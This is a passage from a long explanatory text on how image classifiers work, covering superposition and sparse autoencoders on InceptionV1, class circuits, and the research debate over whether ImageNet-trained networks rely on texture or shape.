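|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Bird | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 1 |
| Dog and bird | 1 | 1 |

The next layer can recover all three features with a weighted sum and a ReLU. If u₁ and u₂ are the activations,

$$\text{dog} = \max(0,\,u_1-u_2),\quad \text{bird} = \max(0,\,u_2-u_1),\quad \text{car} = \max(0,\,u_1+u_2-1)$$

For each of the first three photographs, the correct formula gives 1 and the other two give 0. For the fourth, the formulas give "car" and miss both animals. Superposition therefore uses fewer units but causes errors when certain features occur together. These errors matter little if those features rarely do.

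Inspecting these units one at a time would show that unit 1 responds to dogs and cars and unit 2 to birds and cars. None of them detects only cars, although the next layer can detect cars. Connections between such units are hard to trace. Olah and colleagues point out that if two connected units have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

### Sparse autoencoders

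A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that tries to recover the separate features. It rewrites a layer's activations x as a sum of directions d_i from a large learned dictionary, with only a few of them active at a time:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here f_i(x) is the strength of feature i, which cannot be negative. Training minimizes a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

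The first part is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the active features, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Multiplying by the length of d_i prevents the autoencoder from reducing the penalty by using long directions with small strengths.

In the example above, the autoencoder could reconstruct the activations (1, 1) perfectly in two ways. It could use the car direction (1, 1), which has a length of √2, at a penalty of about 1.41λ, or combine the dog and bird directions at a penalty of 2λ. The autoencoder uses the car direction because its penalty is lower. That is usually right if cars are common and dogs rarely appear with birds, but the autoencoder would also use the car direction for a photograph that showed both animals.

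Gorton (2024) applied this method to the first five layers in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, and Bozoukov (2025) applied it to the next five in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*. Bozoukov's version keeps only the 32 strongest features for each set of activations and minimizes the reconstruction error with no penalty.

| | Gorton | Bozoukov |
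|---|---|---|
| Layers | first convolution to mixed3b | mixed4a to mixed4e |
| Dictionary size relative to the input | 2 to 8 times | 16 times |
| How it limits active features | penalty λ | 32 strongest only |
| Training activations | 5 billion | about 1 billion |
| Positions sampled in each image | 10, favouring strong activations | the 10 strongest |

The ten curve units left gaps between their preferred orientations. Gorton found curve features that closely matched the known units and others that filled several of the gaps. The features that filled gaps were combinations of units, so the earlier catalogue of single units could not have included them.

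Gorton also used the autoencoder to split a unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations. It split mainly into one feature for each orientation and a third that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error and trained two more autoencoders with larger penalties. As the penalty increased, the double-curve feature became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger. This fits Gorton's suspicion, but it also shows that the penalty, which the researcher chooses, affects which features appear.

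Gorton describes the paper as a "very early report" that presents examples rather than a systematic test. For mixed3b, the main experiments used only the units in the branch that applies 5×5 filters. When Gorton later trained an autoencoder on the whole layer, even the feature most concentrated in that branch had only about 80 percent of its positive weight there. An autoencoder trained on one branch therefore misses features that extend across several.

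Bozoukov trained on whole layers to avoid this problem and asked whether branches specialize. Features in the 5×5 branch of mixed4b often responded to animals facing a certain way or standing on one side of the picture, and those in mixed4d and mixed4e to particular kinds of animal. Colour features in mixed4d tended to lie in a 1×1 branch. The specialization was partial, since units in the 5×5 branch of mixed4d generally accounted for between 40 and 60 percent of each animal-part feature.

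Bozoukov also traced a circuit across three of these layers. Features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b feed an animal feature in mixed4c, which feeds features for white fluffy dogs and for dogs' legs in mixed4d. Bozoukov found such links by removing activations associated with one feature and checking which activations in the next layer changed most. The paper shows selected examples and does not catalogue all the features. Its circuit ends in mixed4d, with three modules left before the final layer. Bozoukov cites a circuit that Gorton found between mixed5a and mixed5b, the last two modules, but nobody has connected these circuits into a path from pixels to a class.

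### Circuits for whole classes

Another approach starts at the label and works backwards. Researchers choose a class and automatically remove connections, keeping those that the class score depends on most. The remaining connections lead to the label by design, but the method does not explain what they compute.

*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* tested how well such circuits could replace the original output unit. The typical circuit needed 5.0 percent of the connections to reach 85 percent of the accuracy measured without pruning. With 13.3 percent, it reached 188 percent of that accuracy. The paper suggests that the full network contains competing pathways that interfere with each other. If so, a circuit that outperforms the network is a worse explanation of the network's real decisions because it leaves out something that affects them.

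Circuit size also depends on how researchers extract the circuit and how much accuracy they require it to keep. Andrade (2025) allowed only a small loss of accuracy and reported circuits with 90.9 percent of the original accuracy and an average sparsity of 45.3 percent, so they kept roughly half the network. The circuits in the other study shared from less than 1 percent to more than 99 percent of their connections, so some classes seem to use almost entirely different connections and others almost the same ones.

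*NeurFlow* (2025) groups units automatically and tests the most important ones. Keeping only these units preserved performance much better than keeping the same number of random ones, and disabling them caused a large drop in performance. This is good evidence that the method selects units that matter, but random units are an easy comparison to beat, and a different selection might have done just as well.

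### Why the pieces do not yet explain a decision

Reconstruction error is one obstacle. The penalty in a sparse autoencoder makes the strengths of the features it finds too low. In the example with two units, the best strength for the car feature is about 0.35λ too low, so the reconstruction is exact only when λ is zero. A small error can change the label when two classes have similar scores, for example if "husky" leads "malamute" by 0.1 and the error shifts the difference by 0.2. Researchers can test for this by giving the later layers the reconstruction instead of the original activations and counting how many labels change. Neither Gorton nor Bozoukov reports this test or the size of the reconstruction error.

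Dictionaries also differ from one training run to the next. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that sparse autoencoders do not provide a unique set of features and that individual features can be unstable across runs. The cited experiments on uniqueness, by Patrick Leask and colleagues, used language models. Gorton's experiment with λ is more direct evidence for InceptionV1, but it covered only one unit and changed the penalty instead of repeating the same training. Hu and colleagues also cite a more encouraging result, that the features may change across runs while the space they cover together stays much the same.

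Several circuits can also fit the same behaviour. In the fur-or-snout classifier described earlier, a circuit with only the fur pathway correctly labels a photograph that has both cues, and so does a circuit with only the snout pathway. The network used both pathways, so testing whether each circuit is sufficient cannot identify one of them as the circuit it used.

Researchers who agree on the circuit may still disagree about what it computes. Suppose a unit outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. It computes AND if 1 means "true", but OR if 0 means "true", because its output is then "true" whenever at least one input is.

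In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues searched systematically for such alternatives. They trained small perceptrons to compute logical functions, which allowed them to list every candidate explanation, and found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour and several interpretations of the same circuit. No one can make such a list for InceptionV1, so it is unclear how many alternatives the curve circuit has. The replacement that researchers wrote for it had to respond correctly to curves of many sizes and orientations, which is much harder than matching a single output. That probably rules out many alternatives, but perhaps not all.

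### A test on a known system

In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether the usual methods of neuroscience would work on a system people already understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a microprocessor used in early home computers and game consoles, while it ran three video games. In one experiment, they disabled its transistors one at a time and found that some were necessary for only one game. The transistors perform simple operations that many programs use, but a given game may fail without one because of how that game happens to use it. An experimenter who knew nothing about computers might have wrongly concluded that the chip contained "Donkey Kong transistors" specific to that game.

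Jonas and Kording had complete access to the chip's data. Their methods found real patterns but still did not reveal how the processor works. Similarly, removing the detector for right-facing heads harms the classification of right-facing animals, but this alone does not show that its role is to detect right-facing heads. Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. To establish a role, researchers should predict which later activations an intervention will change and which it will not.

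Hu and colleagues also warn that other parts of a network can compensate for a missing one. The study they cite is about attention heads in language models, and standard convolutional classifiers have no attention heads. Experiments on residual networks show that image classifiers tolerate many block deletions, but not whether the remaining blocks compensate.

The Circuits researchers have a reasonable answer to the microprocessor study. They built curve detectors from their description of the curve circuit, whereas nobody could build a processor from a list of the transistors that each game needs. They also did not rely on removing units. Olah and colleagues add that false claims about circuits are easy to disprove, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. They accept that such claims cover much less than claims about a whole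 network, but hope that, with enough work, researchers can break the larger claims down into smaller ones.

The main difficulty is the amount of work. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months. They argue that most units need far less study, because feature visualizations and photographs together usually reveal a unit's main function at a glance. The experiments in which people used such images to predict the responses of units in image classifiers give reason to doubt this for ordinary activations.

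Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control what a network does. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to correct a fault, but it is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know which feature decided a label. If one circuit depends on fur, another depends on a snout, and each reproduces the label, either circuit alone would give an incomplete account of the decision.

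## Do these networks prefer texture to shape?

Researchers can also study a classifier's decisions without looking inside it, by showing it a picture in which two cues suggest different classes and recording which class it predicts. In the best-known experiment of this kind, the two cues are texture and shape. The result challenged the textbook account, in which late layers recognize objects by their shape.

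### The cue-conflict experiment

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) compared people with four networks trained on ImageNet. They used 16 everyday categories, such as cat, elephant, bottle and airplane. They took shapes from 160 photographs of single objects on a white background (ten per category) and textures from 48 other photographs (three per category). An animal's texture was a close-up of its skin or fur. Manufactured objects often have no characteristic surface, so a "bottle" texture was a photograph of many bottles side by side.

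People and networks named almost all of these photographs correctly. Networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes of the objects, and the gap was even larger on edge drawings. That could mean the networks need texture, but their training images also included nothing like a silhouette or a line drawing. Geirhos and colleagues therefore wanted pictures that look more like photographs and contain both shape and texture cues.

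They made them with style transfer, a method that Leon Gatys and colleagues had published in 2016. An algorithm runs two photographs through a trained network. From the first, the content image, it records a layer's activations, which preserve the layout of the object. From the second, the style image, it records how strongly each pair of channels c and d is active together in a layer, added up over all positions:

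$$G_{cd} = \sum_{i,j} a_c(i,j)\,a_d(i,j)$$

This table of numbers, the Gram matrix, describes which patterns the image contains but not where they are. The algorithm then adjusts the pixels of a new image until its activations resemble those of the content image and its Gram matrices resemble those of the style image. This can produce, for example, an image of a cat with elephant skin.

Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 pictures, five for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category. In 80 of them, the shape and texture came from the same category, so only the other 1,200 count towards the score.

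Ten people each saw all 1,280 pictures in a darkened booth. Each trial began with a small square for 300 milliseconds, followed by the picture for 200 or 300 milliseconds (the paper gives both figures). A noise pattern then covered the screen for 200 milliseconds, to limit further processing in the brain and make the comparison with a single pass through a network fairer. Participants had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons and were told that there was no right or wrong answer. Geirhos and colleagues mapped the networks' 1,000 ImageNet classes onto the same 16 categories.

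If n_s is the number of pictures that someone labels by shape, and n_t the number labelled by texture, the score is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

| | Shape (%) | Texture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

Ten other people were told to ignore the textures and gave almost the same answers as the first group. Another ten were told to ignore the shapes but still showed a substantial shape bias. Deeper networks also favoured texture, as did a ResNet-101 trained on a different collection of photographs.

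The shape-bias percentages leave out every picture that the network labeled as neither its shape nor its texture category. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the full breakdown for a ResNet-50 of their own. It chose the shape category for 11.7 percent of the pictures, the texture category for 48.4 percent, and neither for the remaining 40 percent. Its shape bias is 19.5 percent, calculated from the first two groups only.

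### How training moves the score

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the preference for texture came from the training images rather than the architecture. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, using a faster style transfer method than the one used to make the test pictures. In the resulting set, Stylized-ImageNet, an object's texture no longer helps to identify it. A ResNet-50 trained on this set had a shape bias of 81 percent, compared with 22 percent for one trained on the original photographs.

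Networks whose receptive fields covered at most 9×9 pixels reached 70.0 percent top-5 accuracy on ImageNet but only 10.0 percent on the stylized version. Small patches are enough to classify most ImageNet photographs, so ordinary training does little to make a network learn whole shapes. Training on the stylized images alone lowered top-1 accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1 to 60.2 percent. Networks trained on both sets and then fine-tuned on ImageNet reached 76.7 percent.

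Hermann and colleagues tested whether convolutional networks find shape hard to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures of a large letter built from small copies of another letter, with either the large or the small letter as the correct answer. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed fewer examples to learn the large letter. Replacing the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with local attention, the operation used in transformers, changed the shape bias only slightly, from 23.2 to 20.2 percent.

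Hermann and colleagues then tested how cropping the training images affects shape bias. Networks are usually trained on a random crop of each photograph, which may cover as little as 8 percent of its area. Such a crop often cuts off an object's outline but keeps its surface. When the researchers used centre crops instead, shape bias rose in all four networks they tried. In ResNet-50, it rose from 19.5 to 28.4 percent, while accuracy fell from 76.6 to 70.7 percent.

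Distorting colours, blurring and adding noise also raised the score. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 as these changes were added one after another. "Neither" is the share of pictures whose predicted label matched neither the shape nor the texture.

| Training (each row adds to the one above) | Shape bias (%) | Shape match (%) | Texture match (%) | Neither (%) | ImageNet top-1 accuracy (%) |
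|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 39.9 | 76.6 |
| Colour distortion | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 40.5 | 76.9 |
| Blur and noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 44.4 | 75.9 |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 40.2 | 73.5 |
| More frequent distortion | 55.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 39.6 | 72.0 |
| Three times as many passes | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 38.4 | 71.1 |

The final network labeled images by shape more than three times as often as the standard one did. Its accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet classes also rose from 22.4 to 30.5 percent.

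Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, moved the score further by imitating how human sight develops between birth and the age of 25. Early in training, the network received images that were blurred, almost colourless and poor in contrast. All three improved along curves that the researchers had fitted to measurements of children and adults. To simulate weak contrast vision, they split each image into spatial frequencies, from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail, and removed every component whose power fell below a threshold:

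$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

Here t is the simulated age in months, P_max is the power of the strongest component in the image, and C_t is human contrast sensitivity at that age, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers chose the constants β and λ. The threshold falls as the simulated child grows up, so weaker components gradually appear.

Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0 percent. One version of the new schedule reached a shape bias of 0.70 and an accuracy of 65.0 percent. A second reached 0.83 but lost about 4 points of accuracy, and a third, tuned for shape, reached 0.90. They chose these three versions partly for their shape-bias scores in a search on a smaller collection. That selection cannot explain the whole effect,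 because the same settings also raised shape bias on larger collections and in eight other architectures.

Most of the gain came from contrast. Developing contrast alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, while developing sharpness alone gave 0.41, and all three together gave 0.85. Blur also had a small effect in the ResNet-50 of Hermann and colleagues, where it alone raised the score from 19.5 to 25.2 percent. When Lu and colleagues shuffled the simulated ages, the network chose by shape less often, so the order of the images mattered and not only their variety.

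### Shape information that does not reach the label

A network that labels a picture of a cat with elephant skin "elephant" may still have detected the cat. Hermann and colleagues tested this by using linear probes to identify the shape and the texture in such pictures, where guessing would be right 6.25 percent of the time.

The probes recovered the shape of 77.9 percent of the pictures and the texture of 65.6 percent from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. AlexNet's own labels matched the shape in only 19.3 percent and the texture in 32.1 percent. In ResNet-50, just before the final pooling, the probes recovered the shape in 66.2 percent and the texture in 80.9 percent, while the network's labels matched the shape in 16.3 percent. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on stylized pictures and the networks' own final layers were not. Even so, a label that matches the texture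 does not mean that earlier layers had lost the shape.

Shape became harder to recover late in both networks, after AlexNet's fully connected layers and ResNet-50's average pooling. Hermann and colleagues suggest that the classification layers remove shape information, but part of the loss in ResNet-50 may come from average pooling, which discards the positions of features.

### How strong is each cue in the pictures?

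If one cue is much stronger than the other in the test pictures, the score may reflect the pictures as much as the network. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that style transfer spreads texture across the whole picture, while the shape occupies only the object's area. Convolutional networks add up evidence over positions, so the extra area favours texture.

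An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a network's last feature maps have 49 positions and the cat fills 16 of them. The cat's contours add 2 to the "cat" score at each of those 16 positions, and elephant skin adds 1 to the "elephant" score at all 49. After averaging, "elephant" scores 1.00 and "cat" scores 0.65, even though contours count twice as much as skin wherever both are present. If the background is blank, "elephant" drops to 0.33 and "cat" has the higher score.

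Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, ran this check on 86 networks, including transformers. They used a version of the pictures by Alexa Tartaglini and colleagues that keeps the texture inside the object and blanks out the rest. Shape-bias scores rose consistently and substantially. Blanking the background raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as stylized training raised scores on the original pictures. (These scores include a correction for how well each network recognizes shapes in the first place.)

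Geirhos and colleagues had seen a similar effect in a control experiment of their own, which used object silhouettes cut from photographs of textures. The networks' preference for texture was weaker on these cut-outs than on the style-transfer images. They considered the result much harder to interpret, because the cut-outs do not separate texture and shape as clearly.

Doshi and colleagues argue that a measure of how well a network represents shape should not change when the shape stays the same. But a measure of preference can reasonably change, because blanking the background removes much of the evidence for one of the two answers. The shift therefore does not invalidate the test, but ResNet-50's shape bias of 22 percent applies only to this particular set of pictures.

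The texture cue may also contain shape. Burgert and colleagues show an image of a boat with the texture of chairs, in which the chairs' contours and colours remain. This is hard to avoid when the "texture" of a chair or bottle is a photograph of many chairs or bottles. A network that labels the image "chair" might be recognizing small pieces of chairs by their contours, and the score would count that as a preference for texture.

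Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, looked for such leakage by comparing accuracy across classes. Accuracy on the texture cue correlated with accuracy on pure shapes, which they take as a sign that the cues are mixed. Some classes may be easy to recognize in any form, which would produce the same correlation. They also found that accuracy on the shape cue correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes. Style transfer may therefore preserve local contours better than the outline of the whole object, in which case the test provides little evidence about global shape.

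People often cannot name the textures in the conflict pictures. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture, and they got 78 percent of the shapes right but 42 percent of the textures. Their agreement with one another, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. Some of the 95.9 percent shape bias that people showed in the original experiment may therefore reflect textures they could not name. This weakens the contrast between people and networks more than it weakens the result for networks, which named the textures more often than the shapes.

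Burgert and colleagues also object to the human results because participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of the objects, which may have nudged them towards shape. The icons are unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the group that Geirhos and colleagues told to ignore shapes knew to choose by texture and still often failed. Only repeating the experiment with written category names could show how much the icons contributed.

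### What the ratio leaves out

Other objections concern the score itself. Kim and colleagues compare a network that identifies the shape in 8 percent of pictures and the texture in 2 percent with one that identifies them in 80 and 20 percent. Both have a shape bias of 80 percent, though the second recognizes each cue ten times as often.

For the same reason, a higher shape bias need not mean that a network recognizes more shapes. Hermann and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 to detect how far an image had been rotated, then fitted a classifier on top of it. Its shape bias was 32.3 percent, against 21.9 percent for a network trained with labels in the usual way. Most of this difference arose because it named the texture less often (29.8 against 48.2 percent of pictures), while it named the shape about as often as the other network (14.2 against 13.5 percent). With the stack of distortions in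 the table above, the number of shape answers did rise.

Kim and colleagues found a more extreme case when they rounded the weights of ResNets to fewer and fewer bits. Ordinary accuracy fell, but shape bias on the conflict pictures rose. Someone who looked only at the shape bias score might conclude that damaged networks see more like people.

The list of permitted answers also affects the result. The original test ignores a network's scores for classes outside the 16 categories. Suppose a network's first choice for a picture is "rabbit" and its second is "cat". If "rabbit" is not a permitted answer, the test records "cat", and the network gets credit for recognizing a cat when it would otherwise have answered "rabbit".

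When Kim and colleagues allowed all labels, convolutional networks on average named the shape in 4 percent of the conflict pictures and the texture in 21 percent. With restricted labels, the figures were 20 and 30 percent. Applying the formula to these averages gives shape biases of 16 and 40 percent, both of which indicate a preference for texture. But with all labels allowed, three quarters of the answers matched neither cue, so the 16 percent figure is based on only a quarter of the pictures.

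A network can also score high on shape bias and still be poor at using shape. Lu and colleagues tested networks on pictures in which the parts of a natural scene form the outline of an unrelated object. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape in 8.7 percent of cases. A high-scoring network trained on stylized images reached only 14.3 percent, while the developmental version tuned for shape reached 36.2 percent. Stylized training also did little to improve networks' results on a test by Doshi and colleagues, which measures whether a network uses the arrangement of an object's parts.

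### A benchmark with one cue at a time

Kim and colleagues built a benchmark called REFINED-BIAS to replace the conflict pictures. It has 20 categories of 300 images each. People recognize ten of the categories mainly by shape, such as hourglass and clock, and the other ten mainly by texture, such as strawberry and brain coral. To make a shape image, software isolates the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, it cuts patches of four sizes from inside the object and rearranges them so that no outline remains. People then checked the results by eye.

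Instead of counting correct answers, Kim and colleagues use the rank r of the correct label among all the labels a network can give. Over N images, a network's sensitivity to a cue is

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

If the correct label ranks first for one image, second for another and hundredth for a third, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.50. Shape preference is again a ratio, shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities, but it is reported alongside them.

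The new images are much easier to recognize. Sixty-six people named 99 percent of the shapes and 87 percent of the textures. The top label from convolutional networks was correct, on average, for 46 percent of the shapes and 63 percent of the textures. On these images, a ResNet-50 with basic training had a texture preference of 0.49, almost exactly balanced between texture and shape, compared with 0.77 on the conflict pictures.

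Kim and colleagues then compared 32 ResNet-50s that differed in training. They expected four kinds of training to favour shape, including training on pictures with conflicting cues and training on distorted textures. All four raised shape preference significantly on REFINED-BIAS, but only two did when tested on the conflict pictures. Adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to fool the network, had no significant effect on REFINED-BIAS but a strong effect on the conflict pictures.

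Kim and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that their benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, is the more reliable one, because they did not expect adversarial training to favour either cue. But if adversarial training does make networks favour shape, REFINED-BIAS failed to detect it. Some of the groups were also very small. For example, only three networks were trained on conflicting cues.

The REFINED-BIAS benchmark may help with an older puzzle about how accuracy relates to shape and texture preference. On the conflict pictures, more accurate networks tend to favour texture when researchers vary the training of a single architecture, but shape when they vary the architecture and keep the training fixed. Hermann and colleagues had found the same split. On REFINED-BIAS, higher accuracy goes with a stronger shape preference in both comparisons. Across the 32 ResNet-50s, it also goes with higher sensitivity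 to both cues, so the better networks seem to make better use of texture as well as shape. These are correlations, and better training could raise accuracy and both sensitivities without either causing the other.

REFINED-BIAS also has weaknesses. Its white contours on black are unlike anything in ImageNet, the same problem that led Geirhos and colleagues to use style transfer. The shape and texture images also come from different categories, so a network may score higher on texture because strawberries are easier to recognize than hourglasses. The choice of categories does affect the results, which became mixed when Kim and colleagues added less distinctive ones. Most importantly, each image contains only one cue. The benchmark compares how well a network recognizes shape alone and texture alone, but a network could be equally good at both and still follow texture whenever the two disagree.

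### Conflict and ordinary photographs

ResNet-50's results on the two benchmarks are therefore compatible. Convolutional networks with standard ImageNet training usually follow texture on the style-transfer pictures. The size of that preference depends on how much texture the pictures contain, which labels count and how engineers prepared the training images. The same architecture can score anywhere from about 20 to 90 percent, so the preference is not a fixed property of convolution.

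When shape and texture suggest different classes, the cue that decides the label may not be the one that explains the labels of ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues therefore distinguish preferring a cue from relying on it. Suppose texture adds 5 to the score of its class and shape adds 4. Texture wins on every conflict picture, so the shape bias is zero. On an ordinary photograph of a cat, both cues support "cat", which scores 9. Without the texture, "cat" still scores 4 and the other classes score 0, so the label stays the same. Conflict pictures can't show that this network doesn't need texture to label ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from ordinary images, and concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape.

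## Which visual cues do they need on ordinary images?

To test whether a network needs a cue, researchers can weaken that cue in ordinary photographs and count how many labels stay correct. This method is called suppression, and its usual score is retained accuracy:

$$\text{retained accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy on altered images}}{\text{accuracy on the originals}}$$

A network that correctly labels 90 percent of the original images and 72 percent of the altered ones retains 80 percent of its accuracy. Unlike a cue-conflict picture, each altered photograph still belongs to a single class, so every answer is either right or wrong.

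### Weakening shape, texture and colour

Burgert and colleagues took 800 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, 50 in each of 16 everyday categories, and altered each one in four ways. They weakened shape by cutting the photograph into square patches and shuffling them. A 3×3 grid gives patches about 75 pixels wide, which breaks up the object's global shape but leaves many of its parts intact. A 6×6 grid gives patches about 37 pixels wide, which also breaks up the local shape of the parts. They removed colour by converting the photograph to greyscale.

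To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel p with a weighted average of the pixels q around it:

$$x'(p)=\frac{\sum_q w(p,q)\,x(q)}{\sum_q w(p,q)},\qquad w(p,q)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert p-q\rVert^2}{2\sigma_s^2}-\frac{\lVert x(p)-x(q)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)$$

The weight w falls as two pixels get farther apart or differ more in colour, at rates set by σ_s and σ_c. Neighbouring pixels in a dog's fur have similar colours, so the filter averages them and the individual hairs disappear. If a dark dog stands in front of a white wall, pixels on opposite sides of its outline differ too much in colour to affect each other, so the outline stays fairly sharp.

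Twenty people took the same test. Each saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds, and then chose from an alphabetical list of category names or clicked "not clear". The list did not include the outline icons that may have nudged people towards shape in the cue-conflict experiment.

The table gives retained accuracy in percent. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 are convolutional networks designed to need little computation, ConvNeXtV2 is a successor to ConvNeXt, and CLIP is a transformer trained to match photographs with captions.

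| | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| MobileNetV3 | 80 | 22 | 76 | 86 |
| Vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

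People and networks all lost the most when local shape was weakened, but most networks lost far more than people did. Shuffling preserves the fine texture inside each patch, so a network that needed only fine texture should have kept most of its labels. The ResNet-50 with basic training lost almost three quarters of them. Burgert and colleagues therefore rank local shape first. They also argue that this reliance is not built into the architecture, since a newer training recipe raised the share of labels the same ResNet-50 kept from 28 to 62 percent.

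The scoring rule was stricter for networks than for people. A network's answer counted as correct only if the right category received more than half of the total probability. When Burgert and colleagues accepted the highest-scoring category instead, the result for local shape rose from 28 to 36 percent for the basic ResNet-50 and from 65 to 75 percent for ConvNeXtV2, but the order of the cues stayed the same.

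### Were the tests equally hard?

The alterations differed in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured texture by local contrast and fine detail, and shape by how well the edges in the altered image matched those in the original. By these measures, the bilateral filter left 52 percent of the texture, while 6×6 shuffling left only 18 percent of the shape. The two percentages have no common scale, but a filter that removed more texture might well have lowered the networks' accuracy more.

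Burgert and colleagues mostly picked photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Such photographs probably contain several strong cues, so removing one has little effect. The 16 categories are also broad, and telling a dog from a car takes less detail than telling two breeds of dog apart.

In a further test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average class kept 62 percent of its accuracy with texture weakened and 24 percent with local shape weakened. Texture therefore mattered more than the 800 photographs had suggested, but local shape still mattered more than texture in 88 percent of the classes. Zebra, corn, spider's web and stone wall depended unusually little on local shape, while bath towel and Chesapeake Bay retriever depended unusually heavily on texture.

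The benefit of modern training may also come from exposure to abrupt patch borders. Many modern recipes include CutMix, which creates such borders by pasting a rectangle from one training photograph into another. Burgert and colleagues warn that pretrained networks may benefit from such similarities between training and test images. According to the training settings they list, the four convolutional networks trained with CutMix retained 44 to 65 percent when local shape was weakened, and the four trained without it retained 22 to 42 percent. The recipes differ in many other ways, so CutMix may not be the cause. But a network can score higher on shuffled images because borders disrupt it less, even if it relies on local shape just as much.

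Weakening one cue at a time can also miss cues that substitute for each other, as in the fur-or-snout classifier described earlier. Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened two cues at once, using ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet. Accuracy was highest when they weakened texture and colour, lower when they weakened shape and colour, and close to chance when they weakened shape and texture. This supports their ranking, but the alterations were again unequal in strength. The images meant to keep only shape still contained about half of their texture, while those meant to keep only texture had lost most of their shape.

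### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five collections of medical images and five of satellite and aerial images. These collections have different numbers of classes, so guessing produces different accuracies. To correct for this, they rescaled the score so that chance counts as 0 and the original accuracy as 1:

$$\frac{A_{\text{altered}}-A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{chance}}}$$

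With 16 classes, chance accuracy is 6.25 percent, so a drop from 90 to 30 percent gives a rescaled score of 0.28. The simple ratio would be 0.33.

Removing colour substantially reduced accuracy on most of the medical collections, which include stained tissue, blood cells and skin. The exception was a set of chest X-rays, which have no colour to remove. Weakening texture reduced accuracy moderately for tissue and blood cells but little for retinas and skin. On satellite images, weakening texture reduced accuracy substantially in all five collections, and removing colour also reduced it. Shuffling patches of the satellite images had less effect than it did on everyday photographs, possibly because fields and residential areas look much the same wherever the patches lie.

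Starting from ImageNet weights instead of random ones also made Burgert and colleagues' satellite networks up to 7 percent more sensitive to the loss of shape and up to 20 percent less sensitive to the loss of texture or colour. The same architecture can therefore rely on different cues depending on the images and the starting weights.

### Matching the damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite ranking in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. They argue that accuracy may drop because the network relies heavily on the altered cue, or because the alteration removed a lot of the information that distinguishes the categories. To compare two cues fairly, researchers would have to remove equal amounts of that information.

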